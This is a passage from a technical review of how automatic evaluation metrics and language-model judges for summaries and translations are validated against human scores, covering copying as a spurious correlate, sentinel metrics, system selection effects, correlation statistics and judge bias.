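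| BERTScore recall | 0.66 | 23 |
| Density | 0.65 | 24 |
| METEOR | 0.63 | 25 |
| Summary length | 0.43 | 39 |
| Coverage | 0.35 | 44 |

Density does better than 22 of the 24 metrics, although it does not measure whether new wording is true. This supports the earlier suggestion that copying connects ROUGE-3 to consistency. Copying leaves fewer opportunities to invent facts, and it also raises ROUGE-3 if the references reuse the article's wording.

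Copying text from the source does not guarantee that a summary is consistent with it. In *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), people found at least one of five types of problem in 30% of 1,600 summaries by 16 extractive systems. Most of these problems concerned missing context, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to (15.4% of summaries), but a few changed the meaning. One summary joined two passages from an article about Mount Everest so that more than 200 climbers seemed to have died cleaning up rubbish, when they had died trying to climb the mountain.

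The study defines faithfulness more broadly than SummEval defines consistency. Two of its systems, NEUSUM and BanditSum, averaged 4.98 and 4.99 out of 5 for consistency in SummEval. Part of density's high correlation may therefore come from a rating question under which nearly all copied text counts as correct.

### Testing for a shared cause

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call an attribute such as density a spurious correlate if it correlates with human scores on the evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. Their example is a set of chatbot replies, half professionally written and half ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would be very good at telling the two halves apart, but it would be useless for choosing between two grammatical replies.

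The easiest test is to compare the metric with simple baselines. Durmus and colleagues examined FactCC and DAE, two models trained to detect whether an article supports a summary. On SummEval's individual summaries, FactCC had a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the human scores and 0.59 with density, a measure of how heavily a summary copies from the article. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Both models therefore correlate more strongly with copying than with the quality they are supposed to measure.

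A similar problem appeared in dialogue. On one of three datasets, a simple combination of a reply's length and its predictability under a language model matched human ratings better than any of the trained metrics tested. Neither feature depends on what the other speaker has said.

A second test is to repeat the comparison among systems that copy to a similar degree. Durmus and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy only among systems with a consistency above 4.5 and a density below 30.

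| Score | All systems | Consistent systems with less copying |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The trained metrics lose accuracy along with density, as they would if they relied on copying. But selecting only consistent systems also narrows the range of quality, which alone would push accuracy towards 50%. The values below 50% suggest that the metrics tended to rank these systems in the wrong order, but the evidence is weak because SummEval's table lists only ten abstractive systems with a consistency above 4.5, and about half of their 45 pairs differ by less than 0.1 point.

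The last row gives stronger support. Durmus and colleagues trained a new model to judge faithfulness while a second part of the network was trained to predict density from the same internal features. Training penalised features that made density easy to predict. The resulting metric did better on both the selected systems and the full set, so reducing its reliance on copying did not lower its overall accuracy.

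Fabbri and colleagues report that separating extractive from abstractive systems made little difference to most metrics' correlations. This doesn't rule out copying as the explanation, because abstractive systems also vary in how much they copy. The extractive group has only four systems, with average consistency between 4.97 and 4.99, so its correlations mean very little. Grouping systems by measured density is a better test than grouping them by type.

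A third test is to correlate the metric with a quality it is not supposed to measure. ROUGE compares a summary's content with a reference, so it should correlate best with relevance. But ROUGE-3's tau-b is 0.35 with relevance and 0.71 with consistency. The experts' average scores for relevance and consistency, as printed, have a tau-b of only 0.39 with each other, so ROUGE-3's correlation with consistency is not just a side effect of measuring relevance well.

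Partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for a suspected cause. If M is the metric, H the human score and D density, the formula is

partial = (r(M,H) − r(M,D) × r(H,D)) / √((1 − r(M,D)²) × (1 − r(H,D)²)).

Durmus and colleagues found that density's correlation with the human scores was similar to DAE's. If it is also 0.38, controlling for density lowers DAE's correlation with the human scores from 0.38 to 0.15 and FactCC's from 0.36 to 0.18, which moves DAE from slightly ahead of FactCC to slightly behind it. Copying does prevent some errors, but the adjustment does not penalise a perfect metric for reflecting this, because a metric that reproduced the human scores exactly would still have a partial correlation of 1.

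The same formula works less well with Kendall's tau. Suppose all three scores are normally distributed, and density has a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with both the metric and the human scores and fully explains their agreement. The Pearson partial correlation is then 0, as it should be, but the Kendall partial correlation is about 0.14. A small positive partial tau is therefore not evidence that the metric measures anything beyond copying. Both versions will also be imprecise with only 17 systems.

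### Metrics without the information they need

Researchers can also use baselines that cannot evaluate translations properly, such as the control metrics already mentioned, which Perrella and colleagues call sentinel metrics. Each predicts human translation scores from only the source, only the reference or only the translation, so a good validation method should rank all three low.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* shows that the translation-only sentinel ranked 10th of 26 metrics by pooled Pearson correlation on individual English-to-German translations from 2024, although it could not check them against the source text.

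The source-only and reference-only sentinels give every system the same average, so only a translation-only sentinel can rank systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FluencyX, which was trained only on fluency errors. Across five WMT datasets, it ordered an average of 69.7% of system pairs the same way as the overall human scores. The average was 72.6% for BLEU, which compares each translation with a reference, and 88.9% for the best metric.

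A metric's lead over the sentinel is more informative than its lead over chance. BLEU's 72.6% is 22.6 percentage points above chance (50%) but only three above the sentinel, which cannot measure whether a translation is about the right subject.

SummEval's fluency scores can serve as a rough sentinel metric for consistency, because fluency depends on the summary alone. In the printed averages, the experts' fluency and consistency scores have a tau-b of 0.59. Only four of the 24 metrics clearly exceed that on consistency: ROUGE-3, BERTScore recall, METEOR and SummaQA, which tests whether a summary helps a model answer questions about the article. The comparison is imperfect because the same experts gave both scores and could see the article, so a factual error may have influenced their fluency rating. A cleaner test would be to give a trained metric or language-model judge only the summaries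 and measure how well its consistency scores rank the systems.

### How the mix of systems decides which quality counts

When the human score combines several qualities, the choice of systems affects which of those qualities a metric needs to measure to correlate well with that score. The invented example below shows two sets of translation systems. Adequacy errors distort the source's meaning, and fluency errors make a translation unnatural or ungrammatical. The human score is the total of both kinds of error, so lower is better.

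| Set | System | Adequacy errors | Fluency errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | C | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | D | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | E | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | F | 3.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

In set 1 the systems differ mainly in adequacy, so the total ranks them by adequacy. A metric that measures only fluency has a tau-b of −1, and one that measures only adequacy has a tau-b of 1. In set 2 the metrics and scoring rules are the same, but the systems differ mainly in fluency, and the two values are swapped.

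Shayegh and colleagues found that WMT's data resembles set 1. In all five datasets they studied, from 2023 and 2024, systems varied more in adequacy than in fluency (average variance 0.36 versus 0.12). Ranking systems by adequacy alone reproduced 96% of the pairwise orders in the overall human ranking, while ranking by fluency alone reproduced 76%. The adequacy and fluency rankings ordered 26% to 33% of pairs differently, and a metric can match only one of the two rankings on those pairs.

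Part of this imbalance comes from the scoring rules, because annotators may treat adequacy errors as more severe. To reduce the part that comes from the choice of systems, Shayegh and colleagues built artificial systems from the existing translations. They sorted the translations of each segment by adequacy, then gave the best to the first artificial system, the second best to the next, and so on, which produced systems that differ greatly in adequacy. They did the same for fluency and combined the two sets of systems. The table shows pairwise accuracy, with each metric's rank among 13 metrics in brackets.

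| Metric | WMT systems | Artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | 88.9% (1st) | 80.5% (7th) |
| AdequacyX | 88.1% (4th) | 84.7% (1st) |
| MetricX, retrained | 86.2% (7th) | 83.3% (3rd) |
| FluencyX | 69.7% (13th) | 67.6% (12th) |

CometKiwi 22 XXL and MetricX changed places on the new set. Both predict overall human scores, but CometKiwi leans more towards adequacy. Measuring adequacy still helped on this set: AdequacyX, trained only on adequacy errors, came first, and the overall human ranking still followed adequacy more closely than fluency. The new set reduces the effect of system selection but does not change the scoring rules.

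A later paper criticises the artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that always giving one system the best translations and another the worst makes each system's scores unrealistically uniform. They keep the real systems and give them different weights. Their balance parameter is

β = adequacy variance / (adequacy variance + fluency variance),

with both variances calculated across the weighted systems. A researcher chooses a value of β, and their algorithm finds the weights that achieve it while staying as close as possible to equal. Each pair of systems then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights. Shayegh and Kazemi apply this to soft pairwise accuracy, but the same pair weights could be used in tau-b. With equal weights, the variances in the 2025 study give values of β between 0.69 and 0.88.

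Changing β reordered versions of MetricX and a related metric, xCOMET, on the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, but hardly did so on the 2024 English-to-German data. Shayegh and Kazemi chose these datasets to illustrate the two outcomes, so the datasets do not show how common each outcome is. The method also cannot create variety that the systems lack. In the 2024 Japanese-to-Chinese data, for example, reaching a very different balance would put most of the weight on a few systems.

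The ranking of metrics can depend on which systems a study includes, even when the balance between adequacy and fluency is controlled. Shayegh and Kazemi found that removing systems at random still changed the ranking, and that this balance was not the main cause. A study should therefore also leave out each system in turn and report how much tau-b and the ranking of metrics change.

SummEval avoids part of this difficulty by keeping its four ratings separate, but averaging them would reintroduce it. Across the 17 systems, the variance of the average expert ratings is 0.33 for coherence, 0.27 for consistency, and 0.12 each for fluency and relevance. An overall average would therefore depend mostly on coherence and consistency. Two systems, Improve-abs and GPT-2, account for 78% of the variance in consistency, so without them consistency would have much less influence on the overall ranking.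 Researchers who need a single human score should report the variance of each component and the metric's tau-b with each one.

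## Other statistics for comparing rankings of systems

Kendall's tau-b is widely but not universally used at system level. SummEval and Deutsch and colleagues (2022) use it for summaries. In translation, WMT has never made it the official system-level statistic, and IWSLT's 2026 task uses it for individual segments but uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems. Some papers do not specify a statistic; *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, for example, defines system-level correlation with an unspecified function and mentions Pearson as one option.

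### Where Pearson, Spearman and Kendall disagree

In the invented example below, three metrics score six systems. Humans find the first five nearly equal and the sixth much worse.

| System | Human | Metric U | Metric V | Metric W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 62 | 63 | 65 |
| B | 4.3 | 60 | 64 | 63 |
| C | 4.2 | 64 | 65 | 62 |
| D | 4.1 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| E | 4.0 | 63 | 62 | 60 |
| F | 2.0 | 40 | 61 | 64 |
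| **Pearson** | | **0.97** | 0.46 | −0.25 |
| **Spearman** | | 0.26 | **0.60** | 0.43 |
| **Kendall** | | 0.20 | 0.33 | **0.47** |

Each coefficient is highest for a different metric. Pearson is highest for U, which scores F far below the rest. F accounts for 81% of the variance in the human scores, so U's misordering of the other five systems has little effect on Pearson. Spearman is highest for V, which misplaces several systems but none by more than two positions. Kendall is highest for W, which misorders only four of the 15 pairs. All four involve F, which W ranks second instead of last. This error lowers Spearman more than Kendall because Spearman squares the number of positions by which a system is misplaced.

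The right choice depends on which pairs a developer will compare. Suppose the developer picks two of these systems at random and keeps the one with the higher metric score. Averaged over all 15 pairs, errors lose 0.09 human points with U, 0.17 with V and 0.57 with W. If the developer compares only systems like A to E, however, W orders all ten pairs correctly and U orders six of them wrongly.

### Pairwise accuracy

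Pairwise accuracy is one minus the misranked share discussed earlier. Without ties, it equals (tau-a + 1) / 2, so it ranks any set of metrics in the same order as Kendall's tau. Metric W orders 11 of 15 pairs correctly, which gives an accuracy of 0.73 and a tau-a of 0.47. As Shayegh and colleagues explain, the usual version leaves out pairs that humans tie. The conversion is only approximate when there are such ties.

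Louis and Nenkova reported this measure for summaries in 2013, but translation researchers usually credit it to *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021). That paper used human scores for 4,380 translation systems from Microsoft's own evaluations, which covered 232 translation directions. Each evaluation compared only two to four systems, too few for a useful correlation. Combining score differences from all the evaluations into one correlation did not work either, because some metrics had different ranges for different languages, so a one-point difference could mean much more in one language than in another.

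Counting correctly ordered pairs avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of each difference. The pairs also resembled real decisions, since many compared a strong existing system with a proposed improvement and others compared Microsoft's best system with a competitor's.

The table shows pairwise accuracy for COMET, a metric trained to predict human scores, and for two metrics that match character or word sequences.

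| Pairs included | Number | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Human difference significant at 5% | 1,717 | 96.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Human difference significant at 0.1% | 1,176 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 94.6% |

By subtraction, COMET correctly ordered about 70% of the pairs with no significant difference in human scores, and BLEU about 60%. These pairs make up almost half the data, and another human evaluation might reverse many of them, so Kocmi and colleagues also report accuracy without them. But accuracy without these pairs doesn't test whether a metric gives very different scores to systems that people consider equal.

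Wei and Jia also recommended pairwise accuracy to WMT's organisers in 2021 and considered Kendall's tau equally suitable. In their analysis, accuracy measured on limited, noisy data was very close to their estimate for an unlimited test set with error-free human scores. They also advised the organisers to publish an upper limit on accuracy.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy treats a narrow human preference as if it were certain. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, point out that careful developers also check whether a difference between two systems is significant. Their soft pairwise accuracy therefore compares p-values instead of signs:

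soft pairwise accuracy = mean over all pairs of (1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|).

Each p-value comes from a one-sided permutation test of whether the first system in the pair is better than the second. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that the second is better, and 0.5 is evidence for neither.

Take two systems, I and J, with outputs for four inputs. Human scores for I are higher than those for J by 2, 1, 1 and −1 points, a total of 3. If the systems were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs, four give a total of 3 or more, so the human p-value is 4/16, or 0.25. Suppose a metric scores I higher on all four inputs. Only one of the 16 combinations gives a total that high, so the metric's p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. The pair contributes

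1 − |0.25 − 0.06| = 0.81.

The metric gives its best score to the same system as the humans do, but it loses 0.19 because its scores separate the systems more clearly than the human scores do. Real data has far too many combinations to list, so Thompson and colleagues draw 1,000 at random.

The next table compares the two measures on other pairs.

| Case | Human p | Metric p | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
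|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clearly favour the same system | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Humans see a clear difference, the metric hardly any | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Humans see hardly any difference, the metric a clear one | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Both see hardly any difference, in opposite directions | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both see a clear difference, in opposite directions | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 |

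This can change which metric ranks best. In the example with systems A to F, suppose the human p-value is 0.4 for every pair among the first five, slightly favouring the better system, and 0 for every pair that includes F. Suppose also that metric U has a p-value of 0 for every pair that includes F, and that all other metric p-values are 0.4 or 0.6, depending on which system the metric favours. Soft pairwise accuracy is then 0.92 for U, 0.80 for V and 0.81 for W. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is 0.60, 0.67 and 0.73, which puts U last instead of first.

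Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so Thompson and colleagues could not test directly which measure is more accurate. They tested stability instead, on six WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023. When they removed systems at random, the ranking of metrics changed less under soft pairwise accuracy than under pairwise accuracy. When they used fewer segments, soft pairwise accuracy also gave narrower confidence intervals for the two leading metrics they examined.

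Soft pairwise accuracy also produced fewer ties between metrics. The 2022 English-to-German data has 14 systems and therefore 91 pairs of systems. Ordinary accuracy gave the 21 metrics only 11 different values, with five metrics sharing one of them, while the soft version gave each metric a different value. Of the 210 pairs of metrics, 163 differed significantly under the soft version, compared with 108 under ordinary accuracy.

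The main objection to soft pairwise accuracy is that p-values do not measure how much better one system is than another. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* calls it a heuristic for this reason, and adds that p-values are not calibrated probabilities. P-values also depend on the number of inputs. If a difference has a p-value of 0.20, the same average difference on ten times as many inputs would have a p-value of about 0.004. With enough inputs, nearly every p-value approaches 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy.

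A metric can lose credit for being more precise than the human scores. Suppose both measure the same true difference without bias, but the metric's average has half the standard error. If the human p-value is 0.20, the metric's would typically be about 0.05, so the pair contributes only 0.85. The problem would be worse for summarisation studies that follow Deutsch and colleagues' advice to run the metric on the full test set. With 11,490 inputs for the metric and 100 for the judges, the metric would lose credit on each of the many pairs that it could separate but the judges could not.

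### WMT's changes of statistic

Thompson and colleagues trace how WMT has measured system-level agreement since 2007. The table adds the 2025 edition. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* also lists that edition as using soft pairwise accuracy.

| Editions | Main system-level statistic | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Spearman | It makes fewer assumptions about the scores than Pearson |
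| 2014–2019 | Pearson | Spearman penalises errors equally, whether systems are close or far apart |
| 2020 | Pearson, with Kendall as an additional analysis | Kendall is closer to the task of ranking systems |
| 2021–2023 | Pairwise accuracy | Outlying systems distort Pearson |
| 2024–2025 | Soft pairwise accuracy | Pairwise accuracy ignores how clearly systems differ |

WMT's organisers noted in 2013 that a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between systems. In 2021 WMT adopted pairwise accuracy, which reduced the influence of outliers but again ignored the size of the gaps. Soft pairwise accuracy takes some account of gap size, but an extreme system cannot dominate the result because the p-values it uses lie between 0 and 1.

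For 2026, WMT planned to rank metrics by their correlation with human scores for segments and systems, but its task description did not name the statistics. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a family of translation models, states that the official evaluation again used soft pairwise accuracy for systems and averaged it with Pairwise Difference Pearson, the measure of score differences between translations of the same segment. In the official results that the report reproduces, the four highest-ranked entries it lists, including the team's own unofficial one, scored between 0.918 and 0.924 on soft pairwise accuracy. ChrF, which only matches character sequences, scored 0.890.

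### How well each statistic separates metrics

Researchers comparing metrics usually have to decide which is best, and this is harder when a statistic gives many of them nearly the same value. Gao and colleagues tested for this problem in the 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient described earlier. They applied the same 32 metrics to six datasets of summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and text generated from structured data. Separating the datasets by quality dimension and source gave 30 sets of human scores.

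Their first test measures how well a statistic distinguishes between metrics. For each of the 496 pairs of metrics, they ran a permutation test on the difference between the two metrics' correlations with the human scores, then averaged the p-values. A lower average means the statistic finds clearer differences. If no two metrics differed, the average would be about 0.5.

The second test measures consistency. It splits the inputs randomly in half, ranks the 32 metrics on each half, and computes Kendall's tau between the two rankings. It repeats this 1,000 times and averages the results. A higher average means a more stable ranking.

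| Grouping and coefficient | Average p-value (rank of 12) | Consistency (rank of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Pearson | 0.107 (1st) | 0.774 (1st) |
| Within input, Kendall | 0.149 (6th) | 0.739 (5th) |
| System-level, Pearson | 0.136 (5th) | 0.698 (7th) |
| System-level, Spearman | 0.339 (11th) | 0.485 (12th) |
| System-level, Kendall | 0.381 (12th) | 0.486 (11th) |

System-level Kendall did very badly, far worse than Pearson. Pearson changes whenever any system's average changes, while Kendall changes only when two systems swap places or become tied or untied.

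The choice of datasets makes Kendall's tau look worse than it would in a larger study. By the paper's counts, 20 of the 30 sets of scores come from data with only five or six systems. Five untied systems form ten pairs, so tau can take only 11 values, and many of the 32 metrics must have the same tau as another metric.

The tests favour Pearson in other ways too. The consistency test changes the inputs but keeps the same systems. If one very poor system dominates the Pearson correlation, it does so in both halves, so the two rankings agree. The first test swaps the two metrics' scores output by output, which can make system-level differences look more significant than they are, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of permutation tests. Neither test measures how much the results would change with a new set of systems.

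Gao and colleagues found that system-level and Kendall correlations barely change when a language-model judge gives finer scores, and simulated data later confirmed this. At system level, this insensitivity is not necessarily a fault, because even if a judge gives each of 100 outputs a whole-number score from 1 to 5, the system's average can take 401 values.

### The share of human annotation saved

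*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* proposes a measure for metrics that are used alongside human judgements. Its method combines a few human judgements with many metric scores to estimate the difference between two systems. A metric is useful for this if it makes the estimate more precise, even if the metric alone would pick the wrong system.

The measure, called the prediction-powered saving ratio, is calculated as follows:

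1. Take two systems and subtract one system's human score from the other's on each judged input.
2. Do the same with the metric's scores.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists of differences and square it.
4. Repeat for every pair of systems and average the results.

The squared correlation is the share of the variance in the human differences that the metric can account for. If the correlation for a pair is 0.6, that share is 36%. With a very large number of unjudged inputs, 64 judged inputs then give as precise an estimate as 100 would without the metric. The benefit is smaller when unjudged inputs are limited. With 200 judged and 800 unjudged inputs, the variance of the estimate falls by 0.8 × 36%, or about 29%.

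The paper compares this ratio with four other system-level statistics. The table gives the results for WMT's 2022 English-to-German data, which has 14 systems and 31 metrics, making 465 pairs of metrics.

| Statistic | Different values among 31 metrics | Significant differences of 465 |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau-b | 14 | 196 |
| Spearman | 23 | 284 |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | 31 | 306 |
| Pearson | 31 | 355 |
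| Saving ratio | 31 | 412 |

The saving ratio produced the most significant differences on all six datasets in the study. It also gave the most stable rankings of metrics when the researchers used only some of the inputs. According to the paper, however, the ratio cannot replace the other statistics because it measures something else.

Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a metric whose score differences consistently run opposite to the human ones can still get a high ratio. A constant bias towards one system also leaves the ratio unchanged. If a metric adds 0.3 points to every output of one system, the score differences between that system and another all shift by 0.3, but their correlation with the human differences stays the same. The combined method corrects this bias using the judged inputs, but a developer who relies on the metric alone could choose the wrong system. Tau-b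 can reveal the error because the bias may move that system to the wrong place in the ranking.

### The case for tau-b

These comparisons show that tau-b separates metrics only coarsely, but a statistic can separate metrics well without measuring what a developer needs to know. For example, ranking the 31 metrics by their average score would probably give 31 different values and very stable results, but would not measure their quality. Pearson gave more significant differences than soft pairwise accuracy on all six datasets, yet WMT had good reason to abandon it as the main statistic, because Mathur and colleagues showed that one or two outlying systems can make a poor metric look excellent.

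Tau-b compares systems two at a time, as developers do when choosing between them, and a single outlier has limited influence on it. It also converts easily into the share of pairs that a metric misorders. Soft pairwise accuracy can't be converted this way. In the example above, metric U scores 0.92 even though it misorders six of the 15 pairs.

Tau-b can take only a small number of values, but this is also less of a defect than it seems. If there are no ties, two metrics with the same tau-b order the same number of pairs correctly. Another statistic may distinguish them, but only by using more information, such as the size of the differences or their p-values. Whether that information should count depends on how the developer will use the metric.

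Metric W illustrates the more serious weakness of tau-b, which gives W the highest score of the three metrics although W ranks a very poor system second. Switching to pairwise accuracy would not help, because it counts the same pairs. Soft pairwise accuracy would show the problem if the human scores clearly separate that system from the others. A simpler remedy is to publish a list of the misordered pairs beside tau-b, with the human score difference for each. The list would have four pairs for metric W, with differences of 2.0 to 2.3 points, and six for metric U, with differences of at most 0.4.

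## Validating language models used as judges

A language-model judge can score a summary without a reference. The prompt describes the task, defines one quality dimension, sets a scale, and includes the article and the summary. The model then outputs a number. Rewording the prompt can change the scores, so a validation result applies only to the model and prompt tested.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built such a judge on GPT-4. Their prompt for coherence quotes the same DUC guideline as SummEval's rating form and asks for a score from 1 to 5. G-Eval works in three steps:

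1. The model reads the task and the definition, and writes its own list of evaluation steps.
2. The model receives the prompt again with these steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a single score.
3. A program multiplies each possible score by the probability the model gives it, and adds up the results.

The third step is there because models usually answer in whole numbers and often give one of them, such as 3, more often than the others. Suppose the model gives one summary a 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the weighted scores are 3.2 and 2.8. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used the share of answers at each value as an estimate of its probability. An average of 20 answers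 can take 81 values, compared with five for a single answer.

### G-Eval's results on SummEval

Liu, Iter and colleagues call their correlations "summary-level", which here probably means that they were calculated within each input. The table lists their Kendall correlations next to the system-level values that SummEval reports for ROUGE-1.

| Dimension | G-Eval, individual summaries | ROUGE-1, individual summaries | ROUGE-1, system-level |
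|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.457 | 0.126 | 0.250 |
| Consistency | 0.425 | 0.130 | 0.529 |
| Fluency | 0.455 | 0.094 | 0.524 |
| Relevance | 0.433 | 0.252 | 0.412 |

On individual summaries, G-Eval is far ahead of ROUGE-1 on all four dimensions. Comparing the first column with the last would wrongly suggest that ROUGE-1 beats GPT-4 on consistency and fluency, because the two columns report correlations at different levels. No formula converts one level into the other, so comparing G-Eval with SummEval's table would require first averaging G-Eval's scores for each system.

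Liu, Iter and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 as their main result, although the four values they print (0.582, 0.507, 0.506 and 0.547) average 0.536. Weighting scores by probability raised the reported Spearman average from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered the Kendall average from 0.446 to 0.418. They attribute the higher Kendall value without weighting to the many ties among whole-number scores, and warn against treating it as a real advantage.

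These results describe a model from 2023, but newer judges still often disagree with people about single outputs. In *Play Favorites* (2025), stronger judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than weaker ones, and Spearman correlations with human ratings exceeded 0.4 on completeness and helpfulness, where the human raters agreed most with each other. Han and Kim's 2026 study, described earlier, also found low agreement on single comparisons. The tasks differ too much for these results to show a trend.

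### How an inaccurate judge can rank systems correctly

Even errors that do not average out can leave the ranking of systems intact. Suppose a judge only marks answers as good or bad. It passes good answers with probability s and bad ones with probability f, whichever system wrote them. If a share q of a system's answers is good, the judge passes

f + q × (s − f)

of them. As long as s is larger than f, a better system always gets a higher pass rate. With s at 0.8 and f at 0.3, a system with 60% good answers passes 60% of the time and one with 50% passes 55%. The gap has halved, but the order is right. If the judge is more lenient towards the second system and passes half of its bad answers, that system's pass rate rises to 65% and the order is wrong.

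*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that constant judge behaviour across systems is enough to recover their ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. Suppose the correct scores for bad, medium and good answers are 1, 2 and 3, but a judge gives them averages of 1.5, 2 and 3, whichever system wrote them. A system that writes only medium answers should average 2.0, and one that writes 45% good and 55% bad answers should average 1.9. The judge gives them 2.0 and 2.18, which reverses their order.

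### JuStRank

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested how well judges rank systems. They used 48 judges to score 63 systems' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Eight of the judges were reward models, which developers train to score answers during the training of other models. The other 40 came from prompting ten language models in four ways each.

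The human ranking came from about 300,000 votes on difficult English prompts in Chatbot Arena, and covered 59 of the systems. Gera and colleagues turned each judge's scores into a ranking by four methods:

- the mean score;
- the median score;
- the win rate, which is how often a system's answer outscores other systems' answers to the same prompt;
- the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength that predicts its chance of beating each of the others.

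The choice of model and the form of the prompt both made a significant difference, but the choice of method did not. The table gives Kendall correlations with the human ranking.

| What the judge does | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a number from 0 to 100 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Picks one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Compares the answer with one by an older GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
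| Answers "Is this a good response?", scored by the probability of "yes" | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Mistral Large reached a tau-b of 0.81 when it picked labels. When its scores came from the probability of "yes", it reached 0.73 with the mean score but only 0.36 to 0.42 with the other three ranking methods. Those probabilities tended to be close to 0 or 1, so tiny differences could decide many comparisons. G-Eval also uses probabilities, but it spreads them over five scores, so this result is not evidence against its method.

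The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a correlation of 0.827. If there were no ties, it misordered about 148 of the 1,711 pairs of systems. The next two judges, one a reward model with only eight billion parameters, each misordered at most about four more pairs. The Fisher formula gives a rough 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.87 for the best judge's correlation. Each judge's published rank is based on its best combination of prompt and ranking method, which favours judges whose results vary more between combinations.

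Even a perfect judge might not have reached a correlation of 1, because the judges and the people rated answers to different prompts. The judges scored answers to Arena Hard prompts, which Arena Hard's designers tried to match to the prompts people had voted on.

Gera and colleagues also measured bias towards particular systems. For each system, they subtracted its win rate in human votes from its win rate by the judge's scores, and averaged the difference over its opponents. A system that wins 60% of comparisons by the judge's scores and 50% by human votes has a bias of 0.10. Before comparing biases, they corrected for the judges' tendency to exaggerate differences between systems. For example, where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to score it higher more than 90% of the time. Exaggeration does not change the order of two systems, and it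 can help to order them correctly when there are few outputs to compare.

After this correction, biases towards particular systems remained, and many judges shared them. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. The standard deviation of a judge's bias across systems ranged from 0.06 to 0.14, and judges whose bias varied more tended to rank systems less accurately (a Pearson correlation of −0.56).

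### Preference for related models

A language model used as a judge may give higher scores to text like its own. When Liu, Iter and colleagues had G-Eval score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, the GPT-3.5 summaries got higher average scores even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries. This suggests a bias but doesn't establish it, because the averages all lay within a quarter of a point and the human judges hardly agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.07). SummEval is poorly suited to testing for this bias because its systems are older than these judges.

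A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be right to do so. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify a confound in earlier experiments and estimate that correcting for it could cut the measurement error by 89.6%. JuStRank partly accounts for real differences in quality by comparing the judge's scores with human scores for the same systems. It reports self-bias for 20 combinations of model and prompt. Only four significantly favoured the judge's own model, by 0.09 to 0.16, and ten had zero or negative self-bias.

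Han and Kim measured each judge's preference for models from its own company. They scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and compared each judge's scores with users' votes on the same answers. The second column below shows the extra credit each judge gave its own provider's systems, relative to its average for the other providers. The last two columns show how stable its verdicts were.

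| Judge | Own-provider preference | Same verdict in three runs | Same verdict in both answer orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.17 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.13 | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.14 | 94.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.04 | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.19 | 100.0% | 85.8% |

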